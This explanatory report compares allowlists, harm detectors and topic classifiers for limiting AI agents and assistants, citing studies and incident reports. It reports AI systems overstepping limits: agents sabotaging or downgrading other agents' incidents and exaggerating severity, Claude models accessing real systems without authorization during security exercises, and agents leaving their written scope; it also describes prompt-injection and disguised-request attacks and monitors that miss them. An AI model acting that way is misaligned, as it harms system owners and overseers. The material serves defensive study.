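Here the learned recognizer prevents less harm than the detector and refuses more harmless requests, even though it does nothing by default. The exact list prevents nearly all the harm but refuses almost 13 times as many harmless requests as the detector.

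To generalize, let K be the number of known harmful requests and V the number of unforeseen harmful ones. The detector misses a share d_K of the first group and d_V of the second, and the recognizer accepts shares r_K and r_V. The recognizer lets through less harm if

r_K K + r_V V < d_K K + d_V V

which is the same as

r_V < d_V − (r_K − d_K) K/V

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.60 − 0.05 × 100/90, or about 0.54, so the recognizer is safer than the detector only if it accepts fewer than about 54% of the unforeseen harmful requests. If only 9 of the unforeseen requests were harmful, the limit would fall to about 4%, because the recognizer's weaker handling of known harm would then matter more.

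The next table changes one number at a time. Each cell gives false permits, then false refusals.

| Change | Harm detector | Learned recognizer | Exact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 98 | 64 / 774 | 2 / 1,252 |
| Recognizer accepts 30% of unforeseen requests | 59 / 98 | 37 / 1,017 | 2 / 1,252 |
| Recognizer accepts 10% of unforeseen requests | 59 / 98 | 19 / 1,179 | 2 / 1,252 |
| Detector misses 20% of unforeseen harm | 23 / 98 | 64 / 774 | 2 / 1,252 |
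| Detector misses 90% of unforeseen harm | 86 / 98 | 64 / 774 | 2 / 1,252 |
| Half of unforeseen requests are harmful | 275 / 95 | 280 / 630 | 6 / 896 |
| Recognizer and list accept 99% of permitted kinds | 59 / 98 | 64 / 414 | 2 / 892 |

The case for a learned recognizer depends mostly on how many unforeseen requests it accepts compared with how many harmful ones the detector misses. The best methods accepted from about 1% to 65% of unfamiliar images, depending on the test, so either design could do less harm.

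Lowering that rate usually means accepting fewer permitted requests too, and the table doesn't account for this. In van den Bergh and colleagues' hard ImageNet test, the best system correctly accepted only 69% of known images when set to accept 10% of unknown ones. At those rates, the shop's recognizer would make 19 false permits, as in the third row, but about 3,500 false refusals instead of 1,179.

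Whether fewer false permits justify more false refusals depends on their costs. Switching from the detector to the exact list prevents about 57 false permits and adds about 1,154 false refusals, or 20 for each harmful action prevented. The list is therefore better if a false permit costs more than about 20 times as much as a false refusal. Here are the totals with a $3 cost for each false refusal:

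| Cost of a false permit | Harm detector | Learned recognizer | Exact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $3,834 | $6,162 | $3,870 |
| $3,000 | $177,294 | $194,322 | $9,456 |

For ordinary refunds, the detector and the list cost about the same. For bulk refunds, the list is far cheaper.

Refusing is more attractive if we count only the unforeseen requests. One in ten of them is harmful, so if a false permit costs $60, acting on one costs $6 on average, while refusing it costs $2.70. Refusing them all is worthwhile once a false permit costs more than $27. For the list as a whole, that threshold is higher, about $61, mainly because the list also refuses 450 ordinary requests missing from it. If it covered 99% of permitted kinds of request, the threshold would fall to about $42.

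### When an attacker chooses the requests

All of these calculations treat the mix of requests as fixed. El-Yaniv and Wiener's theory includes an adversary who knows the learning method and picks the worst possible mix of inputs, but the training examples come from that same mix. A real attacker can wait until the system is running, study what it accepts, and send only requests of that kind.

A low error rate is less reassuring when attempts can be repeated. If each attempt independently gets through with probability a, the probability that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − a)^k.

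| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 94% |
| 5% | 20 | 64% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |

Real attempts aren't independent, and this usually favors the attacker. An exact list that accepts 1% of harmful requests does so through particular gaps, such as an entry that is too broad, and a request that fits a gap gets through every time. Once an attacker has found a gap, the false-permit rate for that attacker's requests is close to 100% under any of the three designs.

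Which design does less harm depends on how hard its gaps are to find and how much damage an attacker can do before someone closes them. An exact list has an advantage because its owners can check every entry for mistakes. Nobody can list everything that a learned recognizer or detector would let through, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until it passes.

An attacker also changes the costs in Chow's rule. If a gap lets through 200 wrong refunds of $60 before anyone notices, accepting the first one is a $12,000 mistake. With staff time still at $3, the assistant should act only if the chance of such a mistake is below 0.025%. Showing its error rate is that low would take about 12,000 accepted examples with no mistakes, and those examples would have to come from the same source as the attacker's requests.

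## Should a permitted list name commands, data values or effects?

An exact list lets harm through wherever an entry is too broad, and an entry's breadth depends on what it names. Suppose an assistant reads a manager's inbox and sends email on her behalf. Its permitted list could name a command (send email), data values (send email to Alice and Bob) or an effect (the only change the assistant may cause is that Alice learns when Friday's meeting is).

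| What the assistant tries to do | Command listed | Recipients listed | Effect listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Alice when the meeting is | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Forward the inbox to a stranger | Allows | Stops | Stops |
| Send Alice the payroll file | Allows | Allows | Stops |
| Send Alice one salary a day until she has them all | Allows | Allows | Stops |
| Answer a new customer's question | Allows | Stops | Stops |

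The narrower lists stop more harm, but as the last row shows, they also stop more legitimate work. The effect entry comes closest to what the manager wants but is the hardest to check. Code can compare an address with a list of two addresses, but to check what Alice will learn from a message, the system has to predict how she will read it, so the result is an estimate.

### Commands

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to take away tools it doesn't need. AgentDojo, a widely used security test for agents, includes a defense in which a language model picks the tools the user's task requires and removes the others before the agent starts. The attacks in AgentDojo are prompt injections, instructions hidden in the emails, files or web pages that an agent reads.

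On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues found that choosing once per task which tools to remove cut the share of successful attacks from 46.5% to 11.8%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.2% to 58.3%. With their own software, which checks details such as who will receive a payment, no attack reached its goal and the agent completed 70.8% of the tasks. Removing tools did worse on both measures because it sometimes removed a tool the task needed, and attackers could still use the tools that remained.

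### Values chosen before the agent reads anything

If a list includes data values, someone has to decide which values to permit. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a new list for each task, based only on the user's request. Hidden instructions can't influence this first list, because the agent hasn't read anything yet. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the software blocks any call that matches no rule.

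In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first list permits only a search for that email. The agent finds that Alice wants a summary of recent messages posted to the user's Slack account, so it needs more permissions. The language model proposes a new list, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares it with the old one. The new list takes effect at once unless it permits something extra, in which case it needs approval. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver will flag the addition.

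With the first list fixed for the whole task, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 2.5%. It fell to 1.0% when Shi and colleagues allowed updates and approved every addition automatically. Updates probably helped because 94% of them added no permissions, and many narrowed the list as the agent learned details such as the right recipient. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first list and every addition. Yu and colleagues report that the automatic version completed 76.3% of tasks, compared with 79.4% for an undefended agent.

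Progent did less well when Yu and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with a smaller open model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but task completion also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks involved two requests to pay a bill, such as "pay the bill, like last month". The user hadn't named an account, so a list written from the request couldn't restrict the payment to the right one.

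Yu and colleagues' software blocked these attacks with a fixed rule that the payee must be someone the user had named or paid before. But the correct account number for one of the two bills appeared only in the bill itself, so the software also blocked the legitimate payment. Choosing values in advance works best when the user already knows them.

### Agent-Sentry and the source of a value

The same data value can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user sometimes asks it to email a woman named Lily. In another task, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but a hidden instruction tells the agent to send Lily a message written by an attacker. A single fixed list for both tasks must either include Lily's address and let the attack through or leave it out and block the emails the user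 asks for.

Agent-Sentry, which dates from March 2026, also considers where each value came from. It checks each action in up to three steps:

1. The agent reports the source of every argument, such as the user's request, the contacts list or an incoming email. A classifier uses these sources and the order of earlier actions to label the action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous.
2. If the action is ambiguous, code looks up its sensitive values, such as recipients, account numbers and file names, in an allowlist built from earlier harmless runs. The action goes ahead if the values are on the list and come from a trusted source.
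3. A language model judges any action that is still unresolved by comparing it with the user's request.

In the calendar task, Lily's address is on the list but came from an untrusted source, so the action goes to the language model. The model finds no request to email anyone and blocks the action.

A list written separately for each task could also handle this case, because deleting a calendar event doesn't require sending email. Sequeira and colleagues report that Progent allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs on their benchmark, but they gave it one policy per agent, so this figure doesn't measure per-task lists.

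The lookup in step 2 leaves out message bodies, web addresses and other free text because they change with almost every call. A list of past messages would reject nearly every new one, and a pattern loose enough to accept new messages would probably accept harmful ones too. So an action whose only arguments are free text, such as publishing a web page, can't pass the lookup. For the email assistant, code can check a message's recipients, but checking its content requires a model's judgment.

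Sequeira and colleagues tested step 1 both as a trained classifier and as a set of rules built from hand-written pattern detectors. They used their own benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs and a smaller set of runs on the original tasks from AgentDojo and a similar test, AgentDyn.

| Version and test | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, own benchmark | 96.4% | 96.8% |
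| Rules, own benchmark | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Classifier, original tasks | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Rules, original tasks | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Rules, original tasks, fitted and tested on the same runs | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The last row is the paper's headline result, but it doesn't show how the system handles new runs. The two rows above it do, although the set had only 126 harmless runs, very few for training a classifier. When the researchers fitted the system entirely on their own benchmark, it allowed 64.4% of harmless runs on the original tasks with the classifier and 79.1% with the rules.

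These results are also weak evidence about allowlists. On the researchers' benchmark, the lookup resolved only 0.8% of actions with the classifier and 15.0% with the rules. The classifier learned from labeled attacks as well as harmless runs, so it is partly a harm detector. The rules allow any action that matches none of their patterns, as a denylist does.

### Harm from permitted actions

A permitted list can let harm through even when it requires an exact match on tool and recipient. In 8 of 288 attacks on Yu and colleagues' banking software, a hidden instruction prompted the agent to make a payment, but the agent sent it to someone in the account's payment history. With another model this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and the payments came to $41,250. The user lost the money, although the attacker got none of it. In a test on travel tasks, an agent emailed the user's passport and card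 numbers to an address that the user had named for another purpose. The written policy allowed this because it restricted only who could receive such details.

An agent's permissions usually follow its role, which is broader than its current task. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, had pairs of agents handle security incidents. Each agent was responsible for one incident, but its role let it change both incidents. Both agents needed the same escalation slot to finish on time, and some took the slot by downgrading the other agent's incident or removing it from the queue. Kanchi then enforced the assignments with either a code check or a model acting as judge. Both methods blocked all such interference, and the number of runs in which the other agent needlessly missed its deadline fell from 14 or 15 in 40 to at most one.

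But an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to take the slot. Neither defense detected this, because the agent was allowed to use that tool on that incident. An entry could rule this out only by requiring an accurate severity rating, which someone or something would have to check by assessing the incident.

Kanchi considers it impractical to issue new permissions for every task at scale. Progent is designed to issue them automatically, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from exaggerating the severity, since setting it could be part of the task.

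In another of Kanchi's experiments, what the prompt told the agent mattered more than what the agent was permitted to do. Three models never interfered when the prompt didn't list interference among the available actions, even though they always had the tool for it. When the prompt listed the action and its payoff, and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. Two newer Claude models refused in all 100 runs of a similar test. This suggests that showing some models their full list of permissions could encourage them to use those permissions.

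### Permitted steps that add up to harm

*AGATE* (2026) describes attacks that spread a harmful effect across several operations, such as reading a file, changing a setting and forwarding a message. Each operation can be legitimate on its own, and the harm comes from their order, arguments or combination. Emailing Alice one salary a day works this way, because each email, checked separately, goes to a permitted recipient and discloses little.

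Software can catch this by keeping a running record of what the agent has disclosed. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which an agent based on an open model combined permitted steps in a way that violated the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. Checking each step against the user's intent made no measurable difference, but checking the steps in combination eliminated the violations.

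Some violations can't be found in any single run. Pandey and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose two weeks have the same free slots and differ only in Tuesday's busy hour, which is an ordinary meeting in the first week and a confidential job interview in the second. If the assistant offers Monday in the first week and Thursday in the second because of the interview, its choice reveals something about the reason, even though each message only offers a free slot.

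The rule here is that two runs must disclose the same thing if they differ only in information the assistant may not reveal. A single run can't break this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. So a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never flags a compliant run can't flag any run, and it misses every violation, however capable it is. Nine language models approved almost every step of such a violation when they saw the steps separately, but flagged it when they saw both runs.

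A developer can therefore either compare runs or accept false refusals, for example by blocking every message once the assistant has read a private calendar entry. Comparing runs is also less conclusive for language models because their answers vary randomly. The assistant might have picked Monday one week and Thursday the next by chance, so it takes many runs to show a leak. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

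### Effects

If permitted commands and values can still cause harm, a list could instead name the changes in the world that the agent may cause. Alex Turner proposed this in 2018, using the older term "whitelisting", to prevent side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way, and designers can't think of everything it might break. He suggested permitting a few kinds of change, learned from examples of acceptable behavior, and penalizing all others.

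In his scheme, the agent divides the world into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class. When it acts, some of this probability moves from one class to another. The penalty is proportional to the amount that moves in ways not on the list:

penalty = k × (probability moved by unlisted changes)

Here k sets how much side effects matter. Turner's version also reduces the penalty for shifts that may be due to sensor noise.

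Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes three steps and breaks a vase, and a detour takes five. Before the collision, the robot puts the chance that the object is a vase at 95% and the chance that it is a pile of shards at 5%. Afterwards these figures are reversed, so 0.90 of the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards". With k = 10, the penalty is 9.

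| Route | Goal | Steps | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 10 | −3 | −9 | −2 |
| Around it | 10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

Without the penalty, the direct route would score higher, 7 points to 5. The list works in one direction only, so it can permit turning shards back into a vase without permitting the reverse. The penalty discourages breaking the vase but doesn't forbid it, so the robot would still take the direct route if it saved more than 9 steps.

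Turner tested the idea in 100 small simulated grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With moderate sensor noise, the agent with the list completed every level without breaking a vase, but with more noise it failed up to 10 levels.

### Objections to listing effects

The objection Turner took most seriously was that the agent would also try to prevent changes made by others. The penalty depends on what happens to the objects, whoever causes it, so a robot might stop the owner from throwing out an old vase. It might even lock objects away to keep them from changing. One critic argued that this safeguard would make a well-behaved AI behave badly, which a safeguard shouldn't do.

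Another commenter suggested penalizing only changes that wouldn't have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner replied that this wouldn't be enough, because people react to what an agent does, and the agent would still be penalized for their reactions. He later traced the problem to an assumption that the agent is alone in its world. When other people are present, restricting their freedom is a side effect, but the penalty doesn't count it.

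Critics also raised offsetting, in which an agent undoes the good it has done to keep its overall impact low. An extreme example is an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as it saved. Turner argued that a list of permitted changes avoids this because it can permit curing people without permitting killing them. A commenter doubted this, because the list would also have to permit the long-term consequences of a cure, such as people living longer. Turner replied that offsetting would disappear if the agent stopped taking responsibility for what people do. He conceded that an agent that still took responsibility might cure people and then put them in stasis so that they couldn't break anything.

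The scheme also depends on the agent's categories. If the list doesn't permit breaking up a floor, but the agent comes to see the floor as a set of separate tiles, it could remove them one by one without penalty. Turner acknowledged this and saw no easy way to guarantee that a list would keep its meaning when the agent's categories changed. He also noted that wiping a hard drive with a magnet would carry no penalty, because it would still be a hard drive. Email has the same problem, since its main effect is on what people know, so Turner's method couldn't enforce the entry that limits what Alice learns.

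He suggested replacing fixed classes with a learned map on which similar objects lie close together, and penalizing each change by its distance from the nearest permitted change. This turns the list into a recognizer, and it is hard to make a recognizer pick out the similarities that matter. One commenter asked how an agent could learn from a few examples that it may repaint tiles in any color without also concluding that it may switch traffic lights in any order. Turner agreed that he didn't see how to get this right.

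Someone also asked why an AI that understood its user's values would need such a list. Turner replied that we may not know whether it understands them, so a second safeguard is worth having. He expected the idea to help in the short to medium term but doubted that it would work for much more capable systems. He has since warned that his proposal was written as if rewards specified an agent's goals, when he thinks they only shape what it learns in training. On that view, the penalty may make an agent less inclined to break vases, but it can't stop one that tries.

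### Enforced limits and limits the model must recognize

A written instruction also works only if the model follows it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the exercise covered.

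Anthropic analyzed three of the incidents in depth and found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

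Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. An allowlist that permitted actions only on simulated systems, or only on authorized ones, would have failed in these cases if the model had to decide which systems qualified.

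A second model checking the first can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the systems were simulated. Agent-Sentry has a milder form of this weakness, since it relies on the agent to report where each value came from. It checks some of these reports against the source text, but Sequeira and colleagues say this only makes it less reliant on the agent.

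Newer models may be less prone to the problem. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

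Anthropic believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. A working network block is a very coarse limit, but it applies whatever the model believes about its surroundings. It can fail without anyone noticing, as it did here, but engineers can test for that. Trying to reach an outside address before the exercise began would have revealed the open connection.

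## Can a general language model be held to a narrow job?

Removing a tool or a network connection limits what an agent can do to other systems, but not what it can write. A shop that builds its returns assistant on a general language model also gets a system that can write code, explain tax law and draft a phishing email. To limit the assistant to returns, the shop can state the limit in the prompt, train the model to refuse everything else, put a topic classifier in front of the model, or use a small model trained only on returns.

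### An instruction in the prompt

A model restricted only by an instruction is not trained on where the boundary lies. It has to interpret the written limits to decide whether they cover an unforeseen request.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models keep to a narrow job. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for travel bookings. Each prompt lists what the assistant may do and what it must refuse, and gives a standard reply for anything outside its scope. The bank's assistant, for example, may explain how to activate a card but may not give financial advice.

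For each assistant, ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions, and three people checked them. The out-of-scope requests were 3,351 short questions from the MMLU exam, on subjects such as virology and astronomy. Lei and colleagues then had another model disguise each of these exam questions as a work task for each assistant. A biology question might become a bank form on which the four possible answers are transaction codes. The disguised versions could also include pressure to answer, such as a claim that a refusal would spoil a compliance audit. The researchers say a person can easily see that the underlying question is still out of scope.

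They tested 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Plain out-of-scope requests refused | Disguised out-of-scope requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
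| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Disguised out-of-scope requests got past most of the open models, but even in 2025 the best closed models refused at least 95% of both plain and disguised ones. Still, Lei and colleagues got a Claude Opus model and ChatGPT-5 to answer a coding question by disguising it further. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused far more disguised requests than plain ones, perhaps because the pressure in the disguised versions made them easier to recognize.

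Answering one out-of-scope request can also make a model more likely to answer others. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 68.9% of disguised out-of-scope requests. After it had answered one, it refused only 2.8% of later ones in the same conversation, and its refusals of plain out-of-scope questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With only the first paragraph of the instructions, Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain out-of-scope questions. It refused 85% with six paragraphs and 71% with all eight. Adding a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its original instructions, raised its refusals of disguised requests from 4.2% to 85.4%, and it still accepted 98.3% of in-scope requests. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of in-scope requests, up from 3%, so a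 developer would need to test such a fix on each model.

More recent evidence comes from agents, which must pursue a goal while staying within a limit. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models security tasks with a written scope. When the goal could be reached only by going outside that scope, the models did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. Models with very similar abilities differed widely in how well they stayed within scope. The benchmark is a pilot, so its ranking of models is provisional, but written limits clearly still fail when they conflict with the task.

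### Training the model to refuse

A developer can also train the limit into the model. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to do this. They trained a model to accept some kinds of task and refuse others, then tested it on kinds in neither group, such as answering science questions or writing recipes.

Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to answer permitted requests and to reply "I cannot answer that" to forbidden ones. Preference training showed it a better and a worse reply to each request. A third method, circuit breakers, altered the model so that forbidden requests produced internal activations unrelated to the original ones, which disrupted the answer. The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to accept or reject each request.

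The table shows results for Mistral-7B, an older open model. In each cell, the first figure is for a model limited to language tasks, such as summarizing and judging sentiment, and the second is for a model limited to math and programming. All the trained models also had the written instruction.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Forbidden kinds seen in training: refused | Unseen kinds: refused |
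|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| Preference training | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Probe | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

Fine-tuning works almost perfectly on the kinds of request covered in training, but it can fail on others. The model limited to language tasks refused only 28% of forbidden requests of a new kind, fewer than with the instruction alone. It had learned to refuse math and programming, which is closer to a denylist than to refusing by default. Fine-tuning worked much better when the forbidden examples covered more kinds of task, which fits the evidence that known unknowns help most when they resemble the inputs the model later receives.

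Circuit breakers and probes refused more of the unseen kinds of request, but they have their own drawbacks. The probe for language tasks rejected almost a fifth of permitted requests. A model with circuit breakers often repeats the same few words instead of declining politely, which would puzzle a customer who had asked an innocent question. Circuit breakers were also hard to tune, and a small change in training length could alter the results considerably.

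Yunis and colleagues could also set narrower limits, such as accepting requests to summarize news but not other text. All the training methods did this well when the forbidden examples included other kinds of summary. None of the methods was close to perfect under attack.

Later work hasn't made fine-tuning look more dependable. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples, half of them out of scope, from ten assistants. Refusals of plain out-of-scope questions fell from 59.6% to 2.9% for Qwen-3 (4B) and from 94.2% to 53.6% for Gemma-3 (27B). Gemma-3 did refuse more disguised requests, up from 18.2% to 35.5%.

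An alternative is activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs without changing its weights. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applied a version of it to models that answer questions about images. In most cases, the models refused more out-of-scope questions than with the comparison methods. Lei and colleagues tried steering with three text models and two assistants. It raised a combined score for acceptance and refusal by 3 to 17 points, but they had to search for the best setting for each model and task.

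### A topic classifier in front of the model

A separate classifier can check each request before the general model sees it. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built one that takes a description of the assistant's job and the user's message, and estimates whether the message is off topic. Because the job description is an input, the classifier can serve a new assistant without new training, and it evaluates unfamiliar requests by how well they fit the description.

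GPT-4o wrote the training data because developers usually have no real messages before launch. On 17,201 further examples, two versions of the classifier had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most off-topic messages and raises few false alarms. But GPT-4o also wrote the test messages, which are tidier than the ones real customers send.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, trained small classifiers on genuine queries from the logs of two systems at the bank JPMorgan Chase and on invented violations. To make the violations realistic, they had a second model try to tell them from genuine queries, and used its explanations to improve the instructions for writing the violations.

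For a chatbot that answers questions about cash management, the best off-topic classifier had an average F1 of 0.66 across the two classes and was right 76% of the time. Of the 200 test queries, 154 were on topic, so a system that accepted every query would have been right 77% of the time. The classifier's F1 and accuracy together imply that it caught roughly half of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the on-topic ones. GPT-5.2, given written instructions, did worse, with an average F1 of 0.45.

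Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, trained a detector on permitted text alone, so it needs no examples of what to refuse. As a language model processes a text, their method records the ten most active features at each layer, where a feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognizable concept. In permitted text, it counts how often one feature follows another from one layer to the next. A new text gets a high anomaly score if its sequence of features is unusual compared with those in permitted text.

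This worked well when the other topics were very different from the permitted one. When newsgroup posts were the permitted text, the detector separated them from material such as film reviews with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. When the permitted set was 150 specific kinds of request, from banking questions to mechanical instructions, the AUROC was 0.74 with a small model and 0.84 with a larger one. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the lower scores to features so coarse that many different requests activated the same ones.

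### A small model trained only for the task

The remaining option is to train a model that lacks the extra abilities. A small model trained only on conversations about returns would have no Python in its training data, so it would probably answer a request for code with nonsense. It might not refuse, but it couldn't help much.

A specialized model is also usually worse at its own job than a general one. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) points out that the most competent systems in any field are currently general ones, and suggests that a model may need broad training to learn some narrow skills at all. The paper tentatively found that pruning (removing parts of a larger model) was a better way to make a small specialized model than distillation (training it to imitate a larger model) or training it from scratch.

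However, a pruned model isn't necessarily confined to its specialty. In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025), a Llama model averaged 64.1 on three general tests before pruning and 51.4 afterwards. The method aims to preserve general ability, which helps performance but leaves the smaller model able to do much outside its job.

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) combines a general model with a narrow one. The general model writes an answer, and a small "guide" model, trained from scratch only on text from the permitted field, computes how probable that answer is. If the answer is much more probable under the general model than under the guide, the system discards it and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the system abstains.

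Suppose the general model gives each word of an answer a probability of 0.1, and the system allows this to be up to 4 times the probability the guide gives. If the answer is about medicine, the guide might give each word 0.05. The ratio is 2, so the answer passes. If it's about tax fraud, the guide might give each word 0.01. The ratio is 10, so the system discards the answer.

An attacker could look for a prompt that changes the general model's probabilities, but the guide never sees the prompt. With a single attempt, the system can produce an answer only if the general model's probability for it is at most 4¹⁰ times the guide's. For the answer about tax fraud, that limit is

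4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ = 0.04¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 100 trillion

whatever the prompt says. This is a rare case of a learned recognizer with a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has thought of.

The guarantee applies to each exact answer separately, but the same forbidden advice can be worded in a great many ways. The limits for all those wordings could add up to a large number, and Emde and colleagues say that calculating the total is impractical. They instead checked the limits on a sample of out-of-scope answers.

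A stricter limit makes the system reject more good answers. In a test on medical questions, the system had to reject 15% of good medical answers to keep the probability of every sampled out-of-scope answer below 1 in 100,000. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at that limit, and to 47.7% at a limit of 1 in 10 billion.

Because the guide isn't given the question, it can also approve an answer that fits the field but not the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of asking a tax chatbot how often to shower. The answer "Once a year" might pass because it is a normal thing to say about tax returns.

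### Is "on topic" easier to recognize than "harmful"?

The main argument for checking the topic is that the set of permitted requests is small and its owner can collect examples of it. JPMorgan's researchers could take on-topic queries from the bank's logs, but had to invent most of the violations. A classifier trained to recognize returns requests can reject a question about bombs without having seen any examples of such questions.

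Results from Chua and colleagues support this. They paired harmful prompts from three collections with randomly chosen job descriptions. Without any training on harm, one of their classifiers flagged 74% to 83% of the prompts as off topic, depending on the collection, and the other flagged 86% to 99%. But a random pairing makes nearly every harmful prompt off topic, so the test included almost no harmful requests that match the assistant's job.

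In the JPMorgan study, off-topic queries were harder to recognize than prompt injections. The same method scored 0.66 on off-topic queries and 0.92 on prompt injections, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 and 0.73. The comparison is imperfect because the two classifiers served different systems, the injection classifier had twice as much training data, and prompt injection is only one kind of misuse. Still, the results contradict any general rule that a query's topic is easier to recognize than misuse.

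One difficulty is that topics overlap. Shaheen and Mendelson trained their detector on business news and looked at the technology stories it accepted with the most confidence. Many were about company earnings, including one headlined "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales". When they trained it on technology news, it accepted business stories about software and phone networks. The stories belonged to both topics, so the detector wasn't obviously wrong to accept them.

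People also disagree about scope. In *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and Dawson, 2026), professional security testers judged whether 4,897 actions by AI agents were within the scope of an assignment. Their agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Because of this disagreement, a recognizer trained on such judgments has no consistent boundary to learn.

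A permitted set can be easier to describe by what it excludes. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) gives the example of small talk with a care-home robot, in which almost any subject can come up.

The more serious limitation is that harm can occur within the permitted topic. Emde and colleagues mention a meal-planning tool that suggested toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. Producing recipes is a meal planner's job, yet they cite this case as a reason to keep models within their field. They also acknowledge that a small guide model may be unable to tell a statement from its opposite, so it could approve dangerous medical advice as readily as sound advice.

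A topic check is most useful when the job is narrow and the worst harms are unrelated to it. A returns assistant can use one to turn away questions about weapons, but the check would miss a false damage claim because the claim is on topic.

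## What happened when a coding agent replaced approval prompts with a harm classifier?

A coding agent may need to take many kinds of action even to fix a single bug. It can have to read dozens of files, install packages and run programs it has just written. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this work on the user's own computer. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), it could at first read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or used the network. Users could write rules that let particular commands run without a prompt. The design was therefore an allowlist, with the user deciding whether to permit anything not on it.

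In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced an optional mode in which a classifier reviews actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Claude Code had previously asked for approval by default, and Anthropic published measurements of both approaches. The change offers the closest thing to a comparison of the two designs in everyday use, although most of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

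### How an action gets approved

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes three checks, in this order:

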